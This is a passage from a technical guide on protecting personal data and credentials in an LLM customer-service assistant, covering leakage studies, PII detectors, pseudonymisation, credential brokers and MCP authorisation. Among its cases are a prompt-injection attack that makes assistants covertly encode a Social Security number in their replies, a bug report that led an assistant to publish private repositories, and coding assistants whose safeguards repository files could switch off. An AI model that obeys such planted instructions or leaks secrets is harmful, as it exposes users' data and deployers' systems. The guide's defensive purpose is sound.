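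The trained decoder flagged 64% of the facts that were present and 32% of those that were absent, an advantage of 0.319. An LLM that only looked for facts mentioned in the text had an advantage of 0.058. In one email about work productivity, both detected that the user had taken leave to attend court, because the email mentioned it. Only the trained decoder detected that the user had also read two books about adoption, which was in the context but not in the email.

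The decoder's error rate limits its use to an observer. Suppose 500 of 10,000 customers have a medical note on file. At the rates above, the decoder would correctly flag 319 of them but also flag about 3,030 customers without a note, so only about one flag in ten would be right. If it were set more strictly, to match the simpler LLM judge's 2.4% false alarm rate, it would find 70 of the 500 and wrongly flag 228 other customers. A flag is more useful to an observer who already suspects a particular person than to one searching all customers. The test covered one profile and one model, so the rates could be quite different for others.

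### An active attack on a Social Security number

In the tests so far, the observer only read the model's replies to harmless requests. Fairoze and colleagues instead used an active attack to extract a nine-digit US Social Security number. Through prompt injection, they made a personal assistant encode each digit in a prearranged, innocent-looking feature of its reply, then decoded the number. Their high success rates are weak evidence of how much an assistant leaks when nobody is attacking it.

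The attack was tested in 70 trials on each of two models, with ten different numbers and up to 256,000 text tokens of other material in the context. It recovered the first digit in 97% of trials on Claude Opus 4.6 and 89% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. When that step worked, it recovered the other eight digits in 76.5% of trials on Opus and 47% on Gemini. Overall, it recovered the full number in 52 of 70 trials on Opus and 29 of 70 on Gemini. Asking for the number directly never worked on either model.

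Claude wrote out the raw number in 69 of the 70 trials while working out the encoding, so ordinary code that searched its output for nine digits would have caught nearly all of them. The same code would have caught nothing from Gemini, which never wrote the number out.

### How far the findings reach

The results for secret numbers depend on two conditions. The observer must know the secret's length, because each decoder produces a fixed number of digits. This requirement does little to protect a PIN or a Social Security number, whose length is public. The deployment must also single out the protected value, as an instruction naming a specific field does, because a general request for discretion gives the model no particular number to avoid.

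Storing a two-digit secret as one line in a memory file full of other numbers cut exact recovery from 38% to 3% on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 49% to 1%, which is chance, on GPT-5.4. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, recovery stayed near 60%. With a four-digit secret in the same file, recovery on Gemini was only 1.2%, though that is still 115 times the chance rate.

Preparing the attack is affordable for a determined thief. Fairoze and colleagues put the cost at about $5,000 for four-digit secrets on Claude Opus 4.6, and under $10 for two-digit secrets on the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The observer pays once and can reuse the decoder against every deployment of that model. Neither study included Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, which did not reveal the code in tests by Serpa and colleagues. Their resistance to direct extraction does not show that they would resist this attack, since the models in these studies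 also refused direct requests.

*Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks* is the closest separate confirmation. It used a weaker model to read a stronger model's answers, and reports success rates of up to 80% on models that process images as well as text, and up to 100% when the attacker had some inside information about the system. *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot, 2026) inferred whether a particular text was among the examples an application had retrieved for the model.

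Such studies can count general knowledge as leakage. Flemings, Jiang and colleagues point out in *Estimating Privacy Leakage of Augmented Contextual Knowledge in Language Models* that an answer may match the context because the model learned the same fact in training. Fairoze and colleagues avoid this problem in their number tests by using random digits. Their claim that more capable models leak more is less well supported. It rests partly on a correlation between leakage and a public chatbot ranking, and that correlation loses statistical significance if either of two models is left out.

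Defences are still at an early stage. Holtzman and West told models to concentrate on a decoy word instead of the secret. With Llama, the secret became undetectable and the decoy leaked instead, but with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the decoy barely helped. Kulkarni and colleagues combined answers from several prompts and substantially reduced leakage from one of their two attacks. Fairoze and colleagues suggest training models to produce the protected value as often as any other, which could work for short numbers, but they do not know how to do this for free text. They did not test changes a deployer could make, such as making replies similar in length.

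### What the supplier should fetch only when needed

These traces are a risk when text written with a secret in the model's context reaches someone not entitled to that secret. At the electricity supplier, this could be a customer probing for the fraud rule, a caller who has not yet proved his identity, or a landlord who receives an email about a tenant's account. A customer who reads answers about her own account learns nothing new from the traces.

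If the supplier had left its €75 refund threshold in the prompt, the threshold would be vulnerable to such an attack because it has only two digits, the prompt would mark it as confidential, and it would be the same in every customer's conversation. A four-digit PIN that callers give to call-centre staff is similar. It does not need to reach the model either, because code can compare the caller's PIN with the stored one and return only "match" or "no match".

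| Data | When the model should receive it |
|---|---|
| Caller's four-digit PIN | Never |
| Bank details | When the customer asks to check or change them |
| Note that a household relies on medical equipment | For questions about power cuts or disconnection |
| Missed payments | For questions about payment |
| Bill and meter readings | For questions about that bill |

Code has to enforce this table. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) tested AI agents that exchange trade documents under data-sharing contracts. Protected fields reached the model in all 105 cases when only the prompt restricted them, and in none when code did. The code covered only named fields, so sensitive values elsewhere still got through in all seven cases that tested this. The supplier would have the same problem if staff had typed "on home dialysis" into a general notes field, so the account tool should leave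 that field out unless the task requires it.

Fetching data late protects only the answers written before the data arrives. A medical note fetched for a question about a power cut stays in the conversation history, so it can influence every later answer. The supplier's code should remove the note from the history once it is no longer needed. To write an email to a landlord, the code should start a fresh context that contains only the facts the landlord is entitled to know.

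## Protecting what users type and upload

The supplier chooses which fields its account tool fetches, but it can't control what customers write, and one added her bank account number to a refund request. Software between the message box and the model can keep such details from the model's host. It looks for personal data in each message, then blocks the message, deletes the data or replaces it with placeholders before the application sends the text to the model. If it used placeholders, it puts the real values back into the model's answer. The software has to screen each message before the application saves it, or the conversation history and the log will keep the original.

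### Collecting less

The supplier does not have to protect data that it never receives. Its customers have already logged in, so the assistant has no reason to ask for a name or account number, and the supplier can put a note next to the message box to explain this. When a customer wants to change their bank details, the assistant can open a web form that sends the new number straight to the account system without passing it through the model.

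EU law also requires this restraint. Article 5(1)(c) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets out the principle of data minimisation, which limits an organisation to the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Article 25, on data protection by design and by default, requires the organisation to build such principles into its systems when it plans and runs them, taking account of the risk, the cost and the available technology. By default, a system may process only the personal data needed for each purpose, which limits how much the organisation collects, what it does with the data, how long it keeps it and who can access it. A supplier that sent every chat message unaltered to another company would have to explain why the task required it, although neither article prescribes a filter on messages.

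Models can often answer well without most of the sensitive details in a prompt. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) took real chatbot prompts and tested versions in which each sensitive detail was deleted, generalised ("New York" became "a city in the U.S.") or left alone. They tried the most heavily stripped version first and stopped when a judge model accepted the answer, after software had put the original details back into it. GPT-5 could do without 85.7% of the details and needed only 5.7% in full, whereas a model with half a billion parameters needed 69.7% in full.

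That search is too slow for a live conversation because it repeatedly asks the model the same question. When Zhou and colleagues instead asked models to decide in one pass what to remove, the models mostly left in more than necessary and tended to generalise details they could have deleted. The supplier would do better to set fixed rules for each type of data than to tell the model to use its judgement.

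### How detectors work

The simplest detector is a pattern that describes the shape of a piece of text. An email address, for example, has some characters, an @ sign and a domain. Checking text against a pattern takes well under a millisecond, but different kinds of data can have the same shape. A sixteen-digit number may be a payment card number or an electricity meter's reference number.

A checksum helps to tell card numbers from other strings of digits. Luhn's rule, which card numbers follow, doubles every second digit, starting with the second-to-last and moving left, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. The sum of these results and the remaining digits is a multiple of 10 for a valid number. In 4111 1111 1111 1111, which payment companies use for testing, the doubled digits contribute 22 and the others 8, making 30. The check removes about 90% of false matches, because only one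 random number in ten passes. International bank account numbers (IBANs) have a stricter check based on division by 97.

If a customer mistypes one digit of her sixteen-digit card number, the number fails Luhn's check and the detector lets it through. A thief who guessed that one digit was wrong would have sixteen numbers to try, because in each position exactly one replacement digit makes the number pass the check. The supplier's software should therefore also flag any sixteen digits that follow a word such as "card".

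Names have no fixed format, so pattern matching alone can't find them reliably. Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Redacting Personal Data*, tested detectors on 100 synthetic CVs containing 900 personal details. Pattern matching combined with a search for the CV owner's name caught 88.9% of the details but missed all 100 referees' names, which the system did not know. The supplier can also search for the customer's name and address, which it has from her login, but it will miss her landlord's name if she mentions it.

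Named-entity models fill much of that gap by using the surrounding text to label words as people, places or organisations. The three designs that included one caught every detail and took 13 to 38 milliseconds, compared with about nine seconds for a typical LLM call. The perfect score is weak evidence for how they would perform on customer messages, because all the CVs had the same layout and drew on only five referees' names. The model also labelled the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person until the researchers added a list of exceptions.

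OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a larger classifier that runs on a laptop and marks eight kinds of data, including secrets. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that on a large synthetic dataset the filter found 98% of the personal data (its recall) and 94% of its flags were right (its precision). The filter depends heavily on nearby words. It found 92% of phone numbers when a phrase such as "my home number is" came first, but 32% of numbers on their own. A customer's reply is therefore hard to detect as personal data when it contains only digits, and the supplier could try giving the detector the assistant's question along with the reply. Recall also fell to 63% on data broken up by odd spacing and to 67% on digits written as words.

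A general-purpose LLM can also detect personal data, and often does it best. But if another company hosts the LLM, the supplier has to send that company the data before finding out whether it should be shared.

| Detector | Good at finding | Often misses |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns | Email addresses, phone numbers, keys with a known prefix | Names, digits written as words |
| Patterns with a checksum | Card numbers, IBANs | Numbers with a typing or scanning error |
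| Named-entity models | People and places | Unusual names, personal facts described in prose |
| General-purpose LLMs | Partial names, health or religion described in prose | Data that the writer has partly masked |

### Scores on harder tests

*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages, with 51 types of personal data. It measured each detector's F1, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low, and its recall on the most sensitive types, such as health, religion and date of birth.

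| Detector | F1 | Recall on the most sensitive data |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio (Microsoft's tool, patterns plus a named-entity model) | 0.195 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER (a multilingual entity detector) | 0.320 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.77 |

Presidio found 2% of partial mentions, such as an initial with a surname, while Claude found 84%. Vats and colleagues caution that synthetic text may state a person's religion or illness more plainly than people do, which would inflate the LLMs' scores.

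Presidio did catch everything in the CVs, however, and the Privacy Filter's results vary nearly as much. Its F1 score was 0.96 on the synthetic dataset but 0.545 on a set of legal and medical questions with different labelling rules. Training it on a tenth of that set's training examples raised the score to 0.962. A vendor's headline score is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will work on the supplier's messages, and the supplier would need to label a sample of its own to find out.

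Detection also depends on language. On simple sentences with a helpful phrase in front, the Privacy Filter's recall was 96% in English, 79% in Russian and 72% in Turkish. Training on the right language closes much of the gap. *Redakto* (Saha, Röhr and Bießmann, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.94 using 175,000 German emails, but weaker results on German clinical notes, for which it had only 1,439 labelled examples.

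Redacting private data is difficult partly because people disagree about what counts as private. For *RedactionBench*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) labelled 200 documents by hand and asked 85 people to redact a selection. The participants agreed with 89.4% of the labels for data that nobody should share, such as API keys, but with only 47.7% of those that depended on context. The best of 35 models scored 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing private data and removing too much. On the documents that the participants also redacted, the best models scored 0.81 and the participants scored 0.77. No detector can determine whether "on home dialysis" should reach the model, because that depends on what the customer is asking about.

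### Files and photographs

Uploads add a step before detection because software must first extract the text. Most of the documents behind RedactionBench were PDFs, and Brynjólfsson and colleagues had to repair the extracted text, partly with LLMs, before scoring, so their scores don't reflect the errors they fixed. In a live system, a scanner that misreads a zero in a card number as the letter O can cause both the pattern match and the checksum to fail.

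Redacting the extracted text also does nothing if the application then sends the original picture to a model that reads images. The software has to blank out the area in the picture itself. In a PDF, a program may still be able to read a number covered by a black box. The evaluations above cover only text, so they don't measure error rates for photographs. For a disputed meter reading, it is safest to have separate software read the digits and pass on only those, or to ask the customer to type them.

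### Errors in 100,000 conversations

Suppose 3% of the supplier's monthly conversations contain a bank or card number, and its detector catches 95% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations.

| | Contains a number | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,850 | 970 | 3,820 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 96,030 | 96,180 |
| Total | 3,000 | 97,000 | 100,000 |

About 75% of the flags are right. The other 970 are false alarms, more than six for every missed number.

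Whether false alarms or misses do more harm depends on what the software does when it flags a message. If it blocks the message, 970 people a month have to rewrite something harmless, and a customer whose meter reference keeps setting off the detector may never get an answer. If it replaces the number with a placeholder and restores it later, most false alarms go unnoticed, while each miss sends a bank number to the model's host and leaves it in the history and the log.

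This affects how sensitive the supplier should make the detector. Suppose a looser setting raises recall to 98% but also raises false alarms to 3%. The software catches 90 more numbers but wrongly flags 1,940 more conversations, or about 22 extra false alarms for each extra number caught. That is a reasonable tradeoff if a false alarm only replaces text with a temporary stand-in, but a poor one if it blocks the message.

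### Pasted passwords and keys: block or warn

A customer may type her website password hoping to speed things up, and an employee may paste an error report that contains an access token. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, describe how one pasted key spreads into conversation history, logs, memory and generated code. They work for Corvic AI, which sells a product for storing credentials. They recommend detecting and blocking credentials in chat input and offering a safe way to connect the service instead. Their experiments tested the storage product and did not compare blocking with warning.

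The case for blocking is that the assistant never needs a password, so the user loses nothing by leaving it out, but detection is least reliable for passwords. De Bourcy and colleagues report a recall of 96.5% for secrets in program code, but a quarter of the filter's flags there were wrong. In their short test sentences, it found 71% of secrets that followed a helpful phrase and 36% of those on their own. Passwords are also rare. If 100 of the supplier's 100,000 conversations contained one, a detector with the error rates above would catch 95 and raise 999 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct.

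The supplier can block a suspected secret or warn the customer, depending on how reliable the detection is. Many API keys begin with a fixed prefix, so code can recognise and block them with few mistakes. If a string only looks like a password, it is more sensible to warn the customer and let them send it anyway. The check should run in the browser, before the text leaves the customer's device, and again on the supplier's server in case an old version of the app lacks it. If the message has already been sent, the supplier should advise the customer to change the password.

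### Replacing data and restoring it

Redaction deletes personal data from text, while pseudonymisation replaces it with a stand-in that can be converted back. Card numbers should be redacted, since the supplier's assistant has no use for them. A new bank account number should be pseudonymised, because it is needed to update the bank details. The software replaces the number with a label such as BANK_1 and records the pair in a table. The model reads "my new account is BANK_1" and uses that label to request a change of bank details. Ordinary code looks up the real number when it carries out an approved request.

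Consistent numbering lets the model link mentions of the same person. Yashwant and colleagues gave "ANDRE KOWALCZYK" and "Andre Kowalczyk" the same label but gave "Andre" alone a different one, so a model could treat him as two people. The supplier can avoid this for its own customer by assigning one label to every form of her name.

The table has to stay in the supplier's systems, outside the context window and apart from the redacted conversations. The GDPR's definition of pseudonymisation, quoted in ICTRecht's *Pseudonymisation*, requires that the information needed to reverse it "is kept separately". If the application wrote the table to the same log as the messages, anyone with the log could undo the protection. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) goes further and keeps an encrypted table for each conversation on the user's own device. It also keeps two histories, one with real values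 for the user to read and one with stand-ins for the model. Without the second history, a real name in the first message would be sent to the model with every later message.

The code that replaces labels with the original values should restore a value only in a reply to the customer who supplied it, or in the tool field meant for that kind of value. If it fills in every label, a prompt injection could lead the model to write an email to a stranger that contains BANK_1, and the code would insert the real number even though the model never saw it.

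Jathanna prefers realistic stand-ins, such as an invented name, to labels. His stand-ins scored 94.85% on BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, and labels scored 81.59%. An LLM asked to recover the originals from 100 messages recovered none. He chose the detector's settings on the same messages he tested it on, which probably flatters his detection figures. Realistic stand-ins are also riskier than labels if the system fails to restore the original. A customer who reads "Dear PERSON_1" sees an obvious error, but an invented bank account number could belong to somebody. The supplier should use labels for anything that can move money.

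Other evidence suggests that labels do little harm when the task does not depend on identity. Saha and colleagues trained three classifiers to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, then tested them on redacted judgments. The largest drop in score was from 0.85 to 0.82, and the best classifier scored 0.86 with or without labels. Sorting documents is easier than writing to a customer, but Zhou and colleagues also found that chatbot answers stayed acceptable when the model did not see most details and software restored them afterward. Location is an exception, because if the software replaces a customer's town, the model will answer about power cuts somewhere else. Code should instead look up the outage by account and give the model only the result.

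### When redacted text still identifies someone

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted guidelines on pseudonymisation for consultation in January 2025. According to SCL's summary, *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025), data remains personal if someone can use additional information to link it back to a person. The supplier holds that information in its table, so the GDPR still applies to its copies of the conversations.

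The EDPB commissioned and published an outside expert's report that covers inputs to language models, *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Barbera, 2025). Its first example is a chatbot for customer queries. The EDPB does not guarantee the report's accuracy, so it is guidance rather than a ruling. The law firm MLGTS lists personal data in users' messages among the risks of a model in use, along with the risk that such data could be inferred when no identifying detail is present.

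That inference is possible even from the text alone. Zhou and colleagues asked two LLMs to guess the missing details from the rest of each message, with no other information about the writer. Depending on the dataset, the LLMs recovered 3% to 8% of deleted details and 6% to 15% of generalised ones, so deletion protected the details better. Jathanna cites Sweeney's finding that postcode, date of birth and gender together single out 87% of people in the United States. His software warns users when such a combination appears.

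Attackers with outside information can identify people even from anonymised text. *AgentDoxx* (2026), which studies how well AI agents do this, including with web search, cites an earlier system that identified 9 of 33 scientists in interviews from an Anthropic dataset. Scientists may be easier to find than electricity customers because they publish their work. But a customer who writes that she runs the bakery opposite the station, and that her ovens failed in the March power cut, has identified herself without a name or a number. A detector that looks for names and numbers would find nothing to remove from that message. *RedacBench* (2026) therefore measures whether sensitive facts can still be inferred after redaction. The supplier should keep its redacted conversations confidential and not publish them or share them freely as training material.

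## Keeping credentials away from the model

To answer a customer, the assistant sometimes needs to read the refund rules or her personal data, such as a bill, but it never needs to read the password that logs the supplier's software in to the payment system. The supplier can therefore keep that password away from the model completely.

### Five stages of a credential theft

Kenney and colleagues divide the path from a careless paste to a theft into five stages. Two of these stages disappear if neither the model nor any code it runs can read the credential.

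| Stage | What happens | If the model and its code cannot read the credential |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Someone puts a reusable credential in a message, system prompt, tool definition or configuration file | Disappears |
| Propagation | Software copies it into the context window, history, logs, memory, generated code and error messages | Disappears |
| Trigger | Prompt injection or an ordinary model error leads the model to reveal or misuse it | The model cannot reveal it but can still request a harmful action |
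| Execution | The other system accepts the credential and carries out the action | Remains for every request that the supplier's checks let through |
| Persistence | A thief goes on using the credential from another computer | Remains if the thief gets the credential from somewhere else |

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, describes attackers who write instructions into a tool's name or description, or into the assistant's memory, as well as into messages and documents. Some attackers supply false data with no instruction in it, such as a wrong value for a payment.

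*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2025 incident that shows why the later stages are still needed. Someone posted a malicious bug report in a public GitHub repository, and an assistant that read the report went on to read private repositories and publish their contents. The attacker did not need to see the assistant's access token, because the assistant used it for them. The token covered every repository the user could reach, so hiding it from the model would not have prevented the leak.

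### Secrets in public code and tool settings

Programmers often leave secrets in the code they publish. GitGuardian, a company that sells software for finding exposed secrets, scans public code on GitHub. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new secrets there in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. The total rose because people published 43% more code changes, while the number of secrets per change fell by about 6%.

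The count includes settings files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting models to outside tools. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in these files, and 2,117 of them, or 8.8%, worked when it tested them. It partly blames official setup guides, some of which show users how to put an API key or a full database login directly in the file.

These figures cover only what one company's detectors recognise in public code. Private code is probably worse, since GitGuardian found secrets in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitors and 5.6% of the public ones. The count of 2,117 working secrets may be too low, because GitGuardian has no automatic test for many kinds of secret, but it estimates that about a tenth of working secrets give access to little of value. The count does not show how many secrets thieves used. The MCP figure cannot be compared with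 an earlier year, because the standard only appeared in November 2024.

### Four places to keep a credential

The supplier's model can only fill in requests to five tools. Many programming assistants can do more, because the application runs code the model writes, often with the same file access as the user. The credential's location matters more for these assistants, since the code may be able to read it.

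| Place | What it is | What the agent's own code can read |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | A named value that the operating system gives a program when it starts | The credential, with a single command |
| Configuration file | A text file of settings | The credential, if the code can open the file |
| Secret store | A protected database that releases a secret to a program that proves its identity | The credential, if the agent's own program fetches it |
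| Credential broker | Software outside the model that attaches the credential to an approved request | Only the name of the connection |

GitGuardian advises developers to replace keys in MCP settings files with environment variables that a secret store fills in. This makes it harder to publish a key by accident, but it does not protect the key from a manipulated assistant. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists tools that print environment variables as an example of credential theft. In a 2026 attack that Ganesan describes, a specially written title on a proposed code change hijacked several coding assistants, which leaked the secrets in their environment through the code-hosting site.

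A secret store is still useful because it keeps credentials in one place, where the owner can replace them and see which programs fetched them. A broker usually keeps its own credentials in a secret store too, but the broker fetches them instead of the agent's program. If the agent's program fetches the payment password, any code running inside that program may be able to read it.

Software on a cloud computer can also get credentials from an internal web address. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that a malicious tool server can direct an assistant's software to this address. A broker gives little protection if the agent's code can get a powerful cloud credential there, so the supplier should block the address wherever an assistant runs code.

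### How a broker pays a refund

The broker keeps a record, called a connector, for each outside service. In Corvic's product, the record contains the service's address, the credential, the part of the request where the credential belongs and whether the connector is active. The model receives only the connector's name. With a broker, the €64 refund works like this:

1. The model writes a tool call with the connector name "payments", the account number and the amount.
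2. Ordinary code checks whether this customer may have this refund. If she may not, the request stops here and the broker never receives it.
3. The broker looks up "payments" and takes the payment system's address from its own record.
4. It adds the credential and sends the request to that address over an encrypted connection.
5. The payment system checks the credential, pays the refund and replies.
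6. The broker removes anything in the reply that might contain the credential. The model receives the result, the amount and a reference number.

If the model could choose the address, a planted instruction could send the request, with the credential attached, to an attacker's computer. A service can also answer with a redirect, which tells the sender to repeat the request at another address, and poorly written software would send the credential there too. Kenney and colleagues advise allowing requests only to listed destinations and stopping redirects from carrying credentials elsewhere.

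Ganesan points out that passkeys, which replace passwords on many websites, rely on the same rule. The browser determines which site the user is on, so even a convincing fake site gets nothing that works on the real one. In his design for AI agents, the software around the model reads the destination from the live network connection, and the model cannot override that reading.

The last step matters because error messages often include a copy of the failed request. If that copy contains the credential, the credential enters the context window anyway and spreads from there. Kenney and colleagues recommend removing login headers, cookies and web addresses that contain secrets from logs, while keeping the connector's name, the decision and an identifier that links related entries.

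The broker also has to run separately from the agent. Ganesan found that several coding assistants had safeguards inside the program they were meant to restrain, and that files in a repository could turn those safeguards off. A broker in the same program as the agent would have the same weakness.

One break-in at a broker can expose many credentials. GitGuardian reported that a flaw in Smithery, a service that hosts MCP servers, exposed an access token with too much authority. An attacker could have used the token to run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers and reach thousands of customers' keys. The supplier can reduce this risk by giving the broker only the credentials for its assistant's five tools.

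### Corvic's test of its own broker

Kenney and colleagues tested Corvic's broker on 27 September 2026. They ran code in the product's sandbox, a closed-off environment for running programs. They connected the sandbox to either GitHub or FRED, a database of economic statistics, but never both at once. They decided beforehand what result each of their 16 probes should give.

A sandbox with no network connection would also leak nothing, so the test had to show that the connector worked. A request to GitHub succeeded even though the code that sent it contained no credential. The code then searched for the credential in 20 environment variables, 12 common file locations and its own outgoing request, and found nothing. It also contacted three websites that send back whatever they receive, and none had received the credential. A request to OpenAI failed because it carried no login, so the broker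 had not used GitHub's credential there. The two internal cloud addresses that can hand out credentials did not respond. All 16 probes gave the expected result.

The FRED connector did not work, however. The broker put the key in a request header, but FRED expects it in the web address and rejected the request. Nothing leaked, and Kenney and colleagues scored security separately, so the failure does not count against the 16. It shows that a broker can store a credential safely but still send it incorrectly.

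The researchers also rated eight threats with and without the broker, multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a scale of 1 to 5. The score for secrets pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, and the score for indirect prompt injection fell from 25 to 12. The score for a connector with too much authority fell only from 20 to 15, because the broker does not change what a credential permits. These scores are the researchers' judgments, not measurements.

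The vendor tested its own product on a small sample, so the results show little more than that the design worked in a few cases. The researchers did not test redirects or a hostile destination, or check how the product encrypts stored credentials. They say the most useful next step would be to run a standard prompt injection benchmark against an assistant that uses the broker.

### Making a stolen credential less useful

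Ganesan notes that credentials in a vault are usually still bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. A thief might get one from the broker, a log or the company that issued it. In 2025, thieves used access tokens stolen from Salesloft's Drift chat assistant to read other companies' customer records.

The simplest protection is to give credentials a short lifetime. An API key may work for years, whereas an access token can expire after ten minutes. A thief who copies the token at a random moment can use it for five minutes on average. But a script that requests one refund a second could make 300 requests in that time, so the payment system still needs its own limits.

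Software usually gets a new access token by presenting a refresh token, which lasts longer and therefore needs more protection. The broker should keep the refresh token and never pass it to the agent's code. Some systems replace the refresh token after each use. If a thief and the real owner both hold a copy, one of them will eventually present a token that has already been replaced, and the system can detect the theft.

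An access token can also name the one service it is for, called its audience. If every service rejects access tokens meant for others, one stolen from the document search won't work at the payment system. Another protection ties the access token to a private key that the software uses to sign each request, so a thief who has the access token but not the key cannot make a valid signature.

Ganesan proposes storing such keys in a hardware chip that never releases them, with a separate key for each service. Each signature would include a rising counter. If the service received a number that was not higher than the last one, it would treat the key as copied and cancel it. He has not built the full system. Malicious software on the same computer could request signatures without copying the key, and the check meant to stop this is weaker on some operating systems.

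The broker must prove its identity before it can get access tokens. If it does this with a password in a file, the supplier still has a secret to protect. Workload identity avoids the password by having the platform that runs the broker sign a short-lived statement identifying the program. The service that issues access tokens trusts the platform's signature. GitGuardian recommends SPIFFE, an open standard for this. Ganesan says that workload identity suits cloud services better than developers' laptops and has no step for a person's approval.

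Some services accept only long-lived keys, which their owners have to replace regularly. This is called rotation, and owners often don't do it. More than 64% of the secrets that GitGuardian confirmed as working in 2022 still worked when it retested them in January 2026. GitGuardian explains that programmers copy a key into many programs and fear that changing it will break one of them. With a broker, the supplier has only one copy to change. It can create a new key, switch the connector to it, test it and then cancel the old one.

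Revocation cancels a credential before it expires. It may not take effect at once, because some services check an access token's signature and expiry time without asking the issuer whether the token is still valid. A ten-minute lifetime limits that delay to ten minutes. A long-lived key has no such limit, so the supplier should test that revocation works before needing to use it.

### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

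The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects a client, which is part of the assistant's application, to a server, a program that offers tools. Its *Authorization* specification (2026, version of 28 July) makes authorisation optional. Servers that use authorisation over the web should follow OAuth 2.1, a standard for giving software limited access without handing over the user's password. Servers that run on the user's computer and exchange text directly with the client should take credentials from the environment, where other code on that computer may be able to read them.

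For a server on the web, the process is as follows:

1. The client contacts the MCP server without an access token. The server refuses and tells the client how to find the authorisation server, which issues access tokens.
2. The client opens the user's browser. The user logs in and approves the access, and the client's request names the MCP server that it wants to reach.
3. The authorisation server sends back a one-time code. The client exchanges it for an access token, using a secret that it created for this login, so a thief who intercepts only the code cannot use it.
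4. The client sends the access token in a header with every request. The rules forbid putting it in the web address, which logs often record.
5. The MCP server checks that the access token names it as the audience and rejects any other.

An MCP server often calls another service, but it must not pass on the access token it received from the client. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a separate access token, issued by the other service's authorisation server. If the supplier ran its refund tool as an MCP server, that server would accept one access token from the assistant and use a different one for the payment system.

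The security guide gives several reasons for this rule. If the same access token worked at both services, a client could go straight to the payment system and avoid the refund server's limits. The payment system's log could also show the wrong sender, making an incident harder to investigate. A thief could use the refund server to relay requests with a stolen access token, and a break-in at one service could give access to the others. The audience check depends on the authorisation server naming the audience in the access token, because an MCP server cannot verify it otherwise.

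Under these rules, OAuth permissions (scopes) start small. The MCP server tells the client which scopes an action needs, and the client asks for more when it is refused. The client should request the old scopes together with the new ones to avoid losing permissions. In a long session, an access token that at first only allowed reading bills may therefore come to allow issuing refunds too. The supplier can prevent this by using separate connectors for reading and paying.

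The July version also addresses an attack on clients that use several authorisation servers. An attacker who controls one server might trick the client into sending it an authorisation code that an honest server issued. When a response identifies its sender, the client must now check that identity against the one it recorded at the start. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that this and the other changes apply established OAuth practice to MCP rather than new ideas. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *The New MCP Roadmap*, announced plans for a further release.

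MCP does not keep sessions, so a server that needs to remember something between requests gives the client a reference, such as a shopping cart number, which the client returns as part of a tool call. The model can read and repeat this reference. The server must not accept it as proof of identity, because that would make it a credential in the context window, and should check that it belongs to the user whose access token came with the request.

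Many MCP servers do not use OAuth. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) examined the code of 10,655 MCP servers and found some that leaked access tokens, API keys and passwords. A company that installs someone else's server should check how that server handles credentials, because MCP support guarantees very little about this.

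### The credential for the refund tool

Suppose the supplier's payment company offers a standard key that can issue refunds, list all payments and change the bank account that receives the supplier's income. The supplier should instead ask for a key restricted to issuing refunds and put it in the "payments" connector. A tool that looks up payments should have its own read-only key. This reduces the threat from over-privileged connectors, which barely improved in Corvic's ratings. Whether a refund request should also identify the customer to the payment system depends on whose authority the credential carries.

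Even a restricted key needs a limit on how much it can refund. Suppose the payment company caps refunds at €20,000 a day. A thief who stole a key that the supplier replaces every 30 days could take up to €600,000 if nobody noticed. With an access token that expired after five minutes, the thief could take at most €20,000, or €40,000 if the five minutes spanned midnight. If the payment company offers only long-lived keys, the supplier can ask it to accept requests only from the broker's network address, so that a copied key does not work elsewhere.

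The supplier should test the connector whenever it changes the key or the settings. A one-cent refund to its own test account would show that the payment system accepts the key, and the same kind of test would have caught the mistake in Corvic's FRED connector. The supplier can also give a test connector a worthless key, send a request to a service that redirects it elsewhere, and check that the key is not forwarded. This second test covers the redirect case that Kenney and colleagues left out. Neither test can show whether a particular refund is justified. If planted text leads the model to request a refund for the wrong person and the supplier's code allows it, the broker will attach a valid credential and the payment system will pay.

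## Deciding whose permissions the assistant uses

A broker can keep the payment password away from the model, but the payment system still has to decide whether to carry out a request, based on whose request it is. The supplier can present a request as the assistant's, the user's, or the assistant's on behalf of a named user.

### Three designs

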